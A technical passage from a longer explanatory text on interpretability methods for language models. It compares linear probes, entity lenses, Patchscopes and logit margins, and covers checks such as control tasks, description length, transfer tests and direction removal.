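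The number of subjects per object determines whether a probe can work at all, but it matters much less for a linear map. Across Rohweder and colleagues' 28 relations, the correlation between this number and faithfulness was 0.36, just short of significance, and controlling for it slightly strengthened the entity lens's prediction. Capitals and largest cities are among the most faithful relations, even though each answer has only one subject.

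The number of possible answers does matter when it is very small or very large. For continents, with 189 landmarks per answer, the entity lens put OLMo's answer at a median rank of about 270, yet the linear map matched the model's answer 92% of the time. With so few continents to choose from, a faint signal is enough. Part of the score can even come without any signal about the subject. In the experiment with separate parts, the constant alone, which contains nothing about the individual athlete, gave the right sport for 6 of 24 athletes and the right position for 7. By contrast, the linear map scored far below what the entity lens results predicted for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where the answers are nearly unique and come from a very large set of names.

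Scoring by the first token distorts some of these results. Of the 69 universities in the dataset, 29 begin with "University", and OLMo gave that token for 54 of the 91 people. A map that always produced "University" would score as fairly faithful without connecting anyone to a particular institution. Many parents share a first name, which causes a similar problem, but the maps for parents fail even with this lenient scoring.

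The vector at a subject's name also sometimes seems to represent something else with a similar name. For the actor Barry Sobel, the entity lens gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. For the star rho01 Cnc, it gave "machining" and "manufacturing", apparently because CNC also refers to computerised machine tools. Such confusions could explain why both the probe and the Patchscope found so few constellations on GPT-J. If the vector at a star's name is mostly about machine tools, either method is unlikely to find the constellation there, however the model encodes constellations.

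### Capitals and chief executives

These results help explain why the GPT-J probe did badly on several tasks. On currencies and national foods, the linear map reached 58% and 51%, against 18% and 5% for the probe. The vectors evidently support a linear readout of both relations, so the probe's low scores mainly reflect missing labels, as does its zero on capitals. The comparison is inexact because the map used a well-chosen layer, while the probe's scores are averages over all layers. On tools, the map reached only 29%, so the probe's low score there could reflect missing labels, a relation that is hard to read linearly, or both.

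The relation between companies and their chief executives is the clearest candidate for one that is hard to read linearly because of how the model represents it. No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried scored above 6% at any layer. Scoring by first token can't explain this, since it made the task easier by reducing 287 executives to 208 different first tokens. Lu and colleagues fitted their maps by regression on three quarters of the dataset, over 200 companies, but the result was still comparatively weak. They measured how much closer, in cosine similarity, the map's output was to the true object's vector than the subject's vector was. The improvement was 0.62 for chief executives, compared with 0.94 for landmarks' countries. With a score of 0.62, the map's output is probably in the general region of people's names but not close enough to the right person's name to identify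 it.

A model can hold information that a linear probe can't read. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual unembedding matrix. The model was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe on the same hidden states was only about 20% accurate. The task has thousands of possible examples for 97 answers, so a shortage of labels probably doesn't explain the probe's low accuracy. The linear probe succeeded in the training runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle. Saurez and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers avoid nonlinear encodings because attention and the unembedding matrix read the residual stream linearly. That argument covers only what those components read directly, because an MLP layer can still turn a nonlinear code into a linear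 one later in the network.

A simpler possibility for chief executives is that the vector at the company's name doesn't contain the executive's name yet, because GPT-J may retrieve it only when the prompt requires it. The Patchscope's 48% fits this explanation, because its prompt does require the executive's name. The entity lens's median rank of 32,000 also fits, but that lens is linear and would miss a nonlinear code just as a probe would. The linear results therefore can't distinguish a fact that the vector encodes nonlinearly from one that the model hasn't yet retrieved.

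## When a trained probe does better, and how to check it

In the GPT-J comparison, the probes had many possible answers and few labels. Judging whether a statement is true involves only two answers, and any list of facts supplies plenty of labels. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" is true, and replacing Paris with another city makes it false. This task also allows a simpler training-free method than a Patchscope, which is to ask the model whether the statement is true and compare its scores for "yes" and "no".

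### The probe and the model's own logits

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, made this comparison on logic problems. For each prompt, the model had to judge whether a candidate conclusion follows from the given premises. The 600 problems combine 30 proof structures with 20 topics. Each problem has one valid conclusion and one invalid version that differs by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered yes to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was 50%.

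The training-free method uses the logit margin, the difference between the model's scores for the two answers:

$$m = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})\cdot h_L.$$

Here $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are rows of the unembedding matrix, and $h_L$ is the last hidden state after normalisation. If the model must choose between the two words, it answers yes when $m$ is positive. Other work often reports the same quantity as a probability. For instance, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) divides the probability of "correct" by the total probability of "correct" and "incorrect", which gives $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

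The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at one layer. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the 30 proof structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each structure. They chose the layer using only the training structures, and for the smallest model they chose layer 18 every time. With 1,160 training examples for 1,025 weights, this probe had far better conditions than the currency probe.

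| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Forced choice of yes or no, accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Logit margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Linear probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Margin with a fitted threshold, accuracy (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

AUROC measures ranking, and random guessing scores 0.5. The advantages are calculated from unrounded figures. The probe did better at every size, but most of what it found was already in the output logits. At 8B, the lower end of the 95% interval for its advantage is almost exactly zero.

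The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in its free answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no".

### A misplaced threshold

A model can rank conclusions well and still answer yes every time. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 4.1, 3.6 and 2.7, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5. All six margins are above zero, so the model always answers yes and its accuracy is 50%. But the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, so the AUROC is 0.89. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2.5 leaves only one error, the invalid conclusion at 3.0, and increases accuracy to 83%.

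Qwen3-0.6B behaved similarly. Its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none of its 1,200 margins was negative. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the remaining one, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid. An existing method that estimates the offset from prompts with a meaningless placeholder reached only 56%.

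Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and accuracy to 82%. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the model seems to have learned little about logic from the examples.

The diagnosis also held across 90 variations of the prompt on five models. The further the average margin was from zero, the lower the accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.93. But a threshold can't fix every failure. When the prompt asked for the letters A and B instead of meaningful words, the 4B model's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse.

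Comparing the probe's AUROC with the margin's helps show why the model answers wrongly. If the margin's AUROC is high, a new threshold should fix most errors. If only the probe's is high, the information is in the vectors but the model's readout misses it. If both are near 0.5, there is no sign of the information, at least in linear form. Villuri and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. With four to six moves, the smallest model's margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was little sign of the information. With two or three moves, the margin had 0.59 and the probe 0.70. This was the probe's largest advantage in the study, and it came on a task the model could only partly do.

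He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give an example of information that the readout misses. Early in training, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When they decoded the same hidden state with the unembedding matrix from the end of training, "are" scored higher than "is". The hidden state already contained the information needed to choose the correct verb, but the early unembedding matrix could not yet decode it.

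A larger study suggests that thresholds matter for factual claims as well as logic puzzles. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters on five datasets. Two models both accepted the same false claim for 30.2% of false claims when the study used the models' own yes-or-no answers, and for 9.1% when it used linear probes. Adjusting each model's threshold so that the model said yes as often as its probe did reduced the 30.2% to 13.3%, so the threshold accounts for about four fifths of the difference between the models' answers and the probes.

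The probes' remaining advantage depended on the dataset. On short statements of single facts, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", the probes and the adjusted outputs were indistinguishable. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes cut the rate from 21.0% to 10.2%. A model's outputs may favour a popular error even where its hidden states mark that error as false. But the probes were trained on other TruthfulQA questions, so they could also have learned the typical wording of the dataset's false answers.

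### Do models know more than they output?

These results bear on a popular claim, that language models know facts which their outputs hide. Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that models sometimes encode the right answer while generating a wrong one. The most careful version comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, who define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For a question $q$ with correct answers $A$ and plausible wrong answers $B$, a scoring method $S$ has

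$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big].$$

A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its hidden states gives a higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions covering four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label and a book's author. For each question:

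1. The model generated 1,000 answers by random sampling and one by always choosing the likeliest token.
2. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer if it was missing, and another language model marked each answer right or wrong.
3. They scored every answer in four ways: by its probability, by its probability adjusted for length, by the model's probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, and by a linear probe on the hidden state.

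The probe had the highest average $K$ for every model and relation. Its relative lead over the best output-based score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. When prompted to check the answers, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98. The probe ranked both correct answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") above all four wrong ones, for a perfect $K$ of 1. But its highest score was only 0.465, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

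Villuri and colleagues reply that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits but is missed because the threshold is badly chosen. Their argument is convincing for their own task, but it can't explain the 40%. $K$ depends only on how the scores rank answers to the same question, and a misplaced threshold doesn't change that ranking.

In a more relevant result, they had models write conclusions instead of judging them, and ten simple text features, such as length and format, predicted correctness better than probes did (AUROC 0.947 versus 0.818 for the 4B model). The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone can spot without looking at hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues' main comparison has no text-only baseline. Its answers are short names, which give such a baseline less to use, but sampled wrong answers might still look different from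 official names taken from a database. A classifier trained only on the wording of the answers would show whether they do.

The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the three output-based scores had no training. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but they tested only three. The measured gap depends on how well those scores work, and Llama's is small largely because it is good at checking answers when prompted to. The evidence for some hidden knowledge still seems fairly strong, especially the correct answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, but 40% is better read as an upper estimate for these models and questions.

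Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for facts that appear only rarely in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. A probe scores 84% at separating such facts, and the model expresses them 54% of the time. Because the first figure is a probe's score and the second is a rate of correct answers, the 30-point difference does not measure how much knowledge the model fails to express.

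### Untrained decoders on yes-or-no questions

A Patchscope can also answer yes-or-no questions about a vector, but the available results are poor. Karvonen and colleagues tested trained and untrained decoders on seven datasets held out of training. The questions were about the language of a sentence, the topic of a news story, whether a sentence's subject was singular, whether a headline was about Trump, Obama or China, and whether a historical figure was male. The decoder received one hidden state from near the end of each text. Untrained decoders were close to chance on all seven datasets, while the trained ones did much better.

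Karvonen and colleagues caution that the untrained decoders' failure probably reflects sensitivity to the prompt's format rather than a basic inability. A bad threshold between "yes" and "no" could be one cause. About half the correct answers in each dataset are yes, so a decoder that always answers yes scores 50%, however well its logits separate the two cases. Judged by accuracy alone, Qwen3-0.6B would also appear to have no ability in logic. Comparing the decoder's logits for "yes" and "no" would be an easy way to check for a bad threshold.

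These results also don't show that linear probes are better, because the experiment didn't test any, and none of the seven datasets is about truth. In an informal test on a description of the film *Her*, a trained decoder flagged three statements as doubtful. Two of them were wrong, and the decoder missed one other error. Asking the model follow-up questions about its own statements worked about as well.

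### Control tasks

A probe can score high for several reasons, and each check below tests for a different one. The probe on Qwen3-0.6B, which has an AUROC of 0.964, is a useful example because it has passed only some of the checks.

A trained probe may have learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using vectors from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. These labels follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones.

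| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the one with a hidden layer can learn almost any labels from these vectors, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that the vectors encode grammar. High selectivity shows that the real labels fit some regularity in the vectors that arbitrary labels lack. If selectivity is low, that regularity may still be there, but the probe is too flexible to reveal it.

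A control task needs something that recurs in both the training and test data. In the logic problems, that could be the topic, since all 20 topics occur with every proof structure. The control would assign each topic a random verdict and train the same probe to predict it. The probe might well succeed, because the topic of a text is usually easy to read from its vectors. That would not undermine the 0.964 result, because every topic has equally many valid and invalid conclusions, so knowing the topic can't help with the real task.

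*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for a control task only memorises, which makes the task quite unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe, which reached 74% accuracy on random labels, although other tests suggested that it learned very little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since vectors that make a word easy to identify also make its random label easier to learn.

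A simpler control is to shuffle the real labels. Villuri and colleagues shuffled them within each proof structure and obtained $p \le 0.001$, so their result is unlikely to be due to chance. Shuffling can also rule out a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Patching in states from early in the reasoning works more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5.

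### Description length

Accuracy doesn't show how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. Suppose two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. She sends a first small block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. With $K$ possible labels and blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total number of bits is

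$$L = |B_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\,\sum_{m\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{\hat p_{j-1}(o_m\mid h_m)},$$

where $o_m$ is the correct label for the hidden state $h_m$, and $\hat p_{j-1}$ is the probability from a probe trained on the first $j-1$ blocks. A probe that predicts well after a few examples gives a short code, whereas one that has to memorise thousands of cases first gives a long one.

On Hewitt and Liang's task, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones. The code lengths showed a much clearer difference, at 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the random labels was still nearly twice as long. The code lengths hardly changed with the size of the probe or the random seed, but the order of the layers by accuracy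 sometimes did.

A short code shows that the labels follow a pattern that is easy to learn from the vectors, but not that the model uses the pattern. A long code can mean that the pattern is weak, or that a different kind of probe would suit it better.

For the logic problems, description length could show how much the probe has to learn from labels to gain its advantage over the margin. Sending 1,200 yes-or-no labels without a predictor takes 1,200 bits. A predictor that is right 81% of the time, like the margin with its new threshold, cuts this to about 840, and one that is right 90% of the time, like the probe, cuts it to about 560. But those figures leave out the extra bits needed while the predictor is still learning. A few examples can set the margin's threshold and scale, whereas the probe has 1,025 weights to fit. If the probe's full code were no shorter than the margin's, most of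 the probe's advantage would come from the labels it trained on. The blocks should consist of whole proof structures, so that each prediction concerns a structure the probe hasn't seen.

### Untrained models, random features and the text alone

Even a network with random weights produces vectors that vary with its input, and a probe can use those differences. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's layers above the word embeddings with random matrices. On a larger set of texts, probes for parts of speech reached 95.7% accuracy on the random model, compared with 97.8% on the trained one. A probe's score is therefore evidence that the model learned a property only to the extent that it exceeds the score on an untrained copy. Description length again separated the two models more clearly than accuracy did, with 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one.

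He et al. combine several such baselines. They train one probe on the hidden states of the untrained model, another on only the words of the prompt, and a third on random numbers. The third should score at chance. If it doesn't, the experiment has a flaw, such as copies of the same item in both the training and test data.

The most relevant baseline for truth judgements uses only the words of the prompt, because false statements often sound odd. In the logic problems, word overlap between the premises and conclusion gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder gave 0.642. A more demanding test removed the premises, which made it impossible to tell whether the conclusion followed. A probe on the hidden states still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Much of the 0.962 therefore comes from how plausible the conclusion sounds.

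How well a probe can score without the premises depends on the type of error. For negated conclusions, the probe scored 0.933 without any premises. For conclusions that swap two roles but keep the same words, it scored 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. The role-swap result is much better evidence that the vectors encode whether the conclusion follows. The grid task prevents a probe from scoring well on the stated position alone, because every wrong position is the right answer for some other path. A probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.500.

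Testing the probe on lower layers can partly substitute for testing it on an untrained model. The probe on Qwen3-0.6B scored at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and reached about 0.95 by layer 16. If the words alone were enough, it should have scored well at much earlier layers.

### Transfer to new datasets

A probe may rely on a quirk of its training set. Villuri and colleagues checked for this by testing the probe on proof structures left out of its training data, and it scored at least 0.90 on each of the 30 structures. It also did well on 503 invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules rather than a language model. But all of these tests use problems from one collection of artificial logic problems.

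They also report an AUROC of 0.990 for a probe trained on Qwen3-0.6B and applied to Phi-3.5, and infer that the two models share the computation. But one linear probe can't read both models, because Qwen's vectors have 1,024 numbers and Phi's have 3,072. Most likely they trained a new probe on Phi's vectors, which would show that both models encode validity, but not that both encode it in the same way.

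The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports a broader test, with about 1,500 probes trained on Llama 2 13B, an older model, using 18 datasets and eight methods. It divided each probe's accuracy on a new dataset by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. Among probes from the middle and late layers, 36% averaged more than 80% on this measure. The best probe averaged 92.8% and was trained only on classifying encyclopedia articles by topic.

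These percentages make the results look better than they are, because guessing alone would score well above zero. On a yes-or-no dataset, guessing recovers about half of the best probe's accuracy if that probe is 99% accurate, and 80% if it is only 62% accurate. Including raw accuracies alongside the ratios would make the results easier to interpret.

Good transfer rules out cues specific to one dataset, but not a property that correlates with truth in every dataset, most obviously how likely the text is. Negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China" can test for this, because the true ones tend to be less likely than the false ones. A comment on the post reports correlations of −0.63 and −0.89 between truth and likelihood on two datasets of such statements. Truth probes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 often transferred to these datasets, so those probes must have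 measured more than likelihood.

Poor transfer is harder to interpret. The model may represent truth differently in the two datasets, or the probe may have learned an irrelevant feature of the first. The probe may also rank the new statements correctly but have its threshold in the wrong place, as happened with Qwen3-0.6B. One should therefore compare AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, before concluding that the direction has failed. Gorbett and colleagues reset the threshold on a new dataset so that the probe's rate of positive predictions matches its rate in training, which requires no new labels.

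### Removing the direction

None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe found. For that, one has to change the vector and see what happens. Let $w$ be the direction that the probe reads, and $\bar h$ the average hidden state at that layer. Replacing each hidden state by

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\bar h)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

makes the component along $w$ the same for every input and leaves everything else alone. The probe's score is then constant, so it can no longer tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. The remaining layers run as usual on the edited vector. If the model's judgements get much worse, and removing random directions of the same kind does little, the later layers depended on that direction.

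Villuri and colleagues did not run this test, and they describe their probes as only correlational. On Qwen3-0.6B, the margin's AUROC would be a better measure than the answers, because the model outputs yes for every question and might still do so after the edit even if the direction matters a great deal. A fall in AUROC from 0.887 to near 0.5 after an edit at layer 18 would be strong evidence that the model's output depends on what the probe reads. Setting the component to its average instead of zero is also important, because zeroing it could shift all the margins together and change answers just by moving margins across the threshold. The 4B model would be easier to test because it is right 93% of the time, so its accuracy has room to fall.

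If nothing changes, the model may not use the direction, or it may hold the same information in other directions that the probe didn't find. Training a new probe on the edited vectors would test for those directions. Attention may also have copied the information to other positions before the edit, in which case one has to remove it there too.

A related test is to add a direction. Hernandez and colleagues made GPT-J name a different capital by adding directions found with their maps, which shows that those directions affect the output. Marks and Tegmark, cited by Gorbett and colleagues, compared several kinds of linear probe for truth by intervening on the model. The simplest direction, the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements, had the strongest effect. Logistic regression fits whatever best separates the labels, which can include features that merely accompany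 truth in the training data. The most accurate probe may therefore not be the best one for finding out what the model uses.
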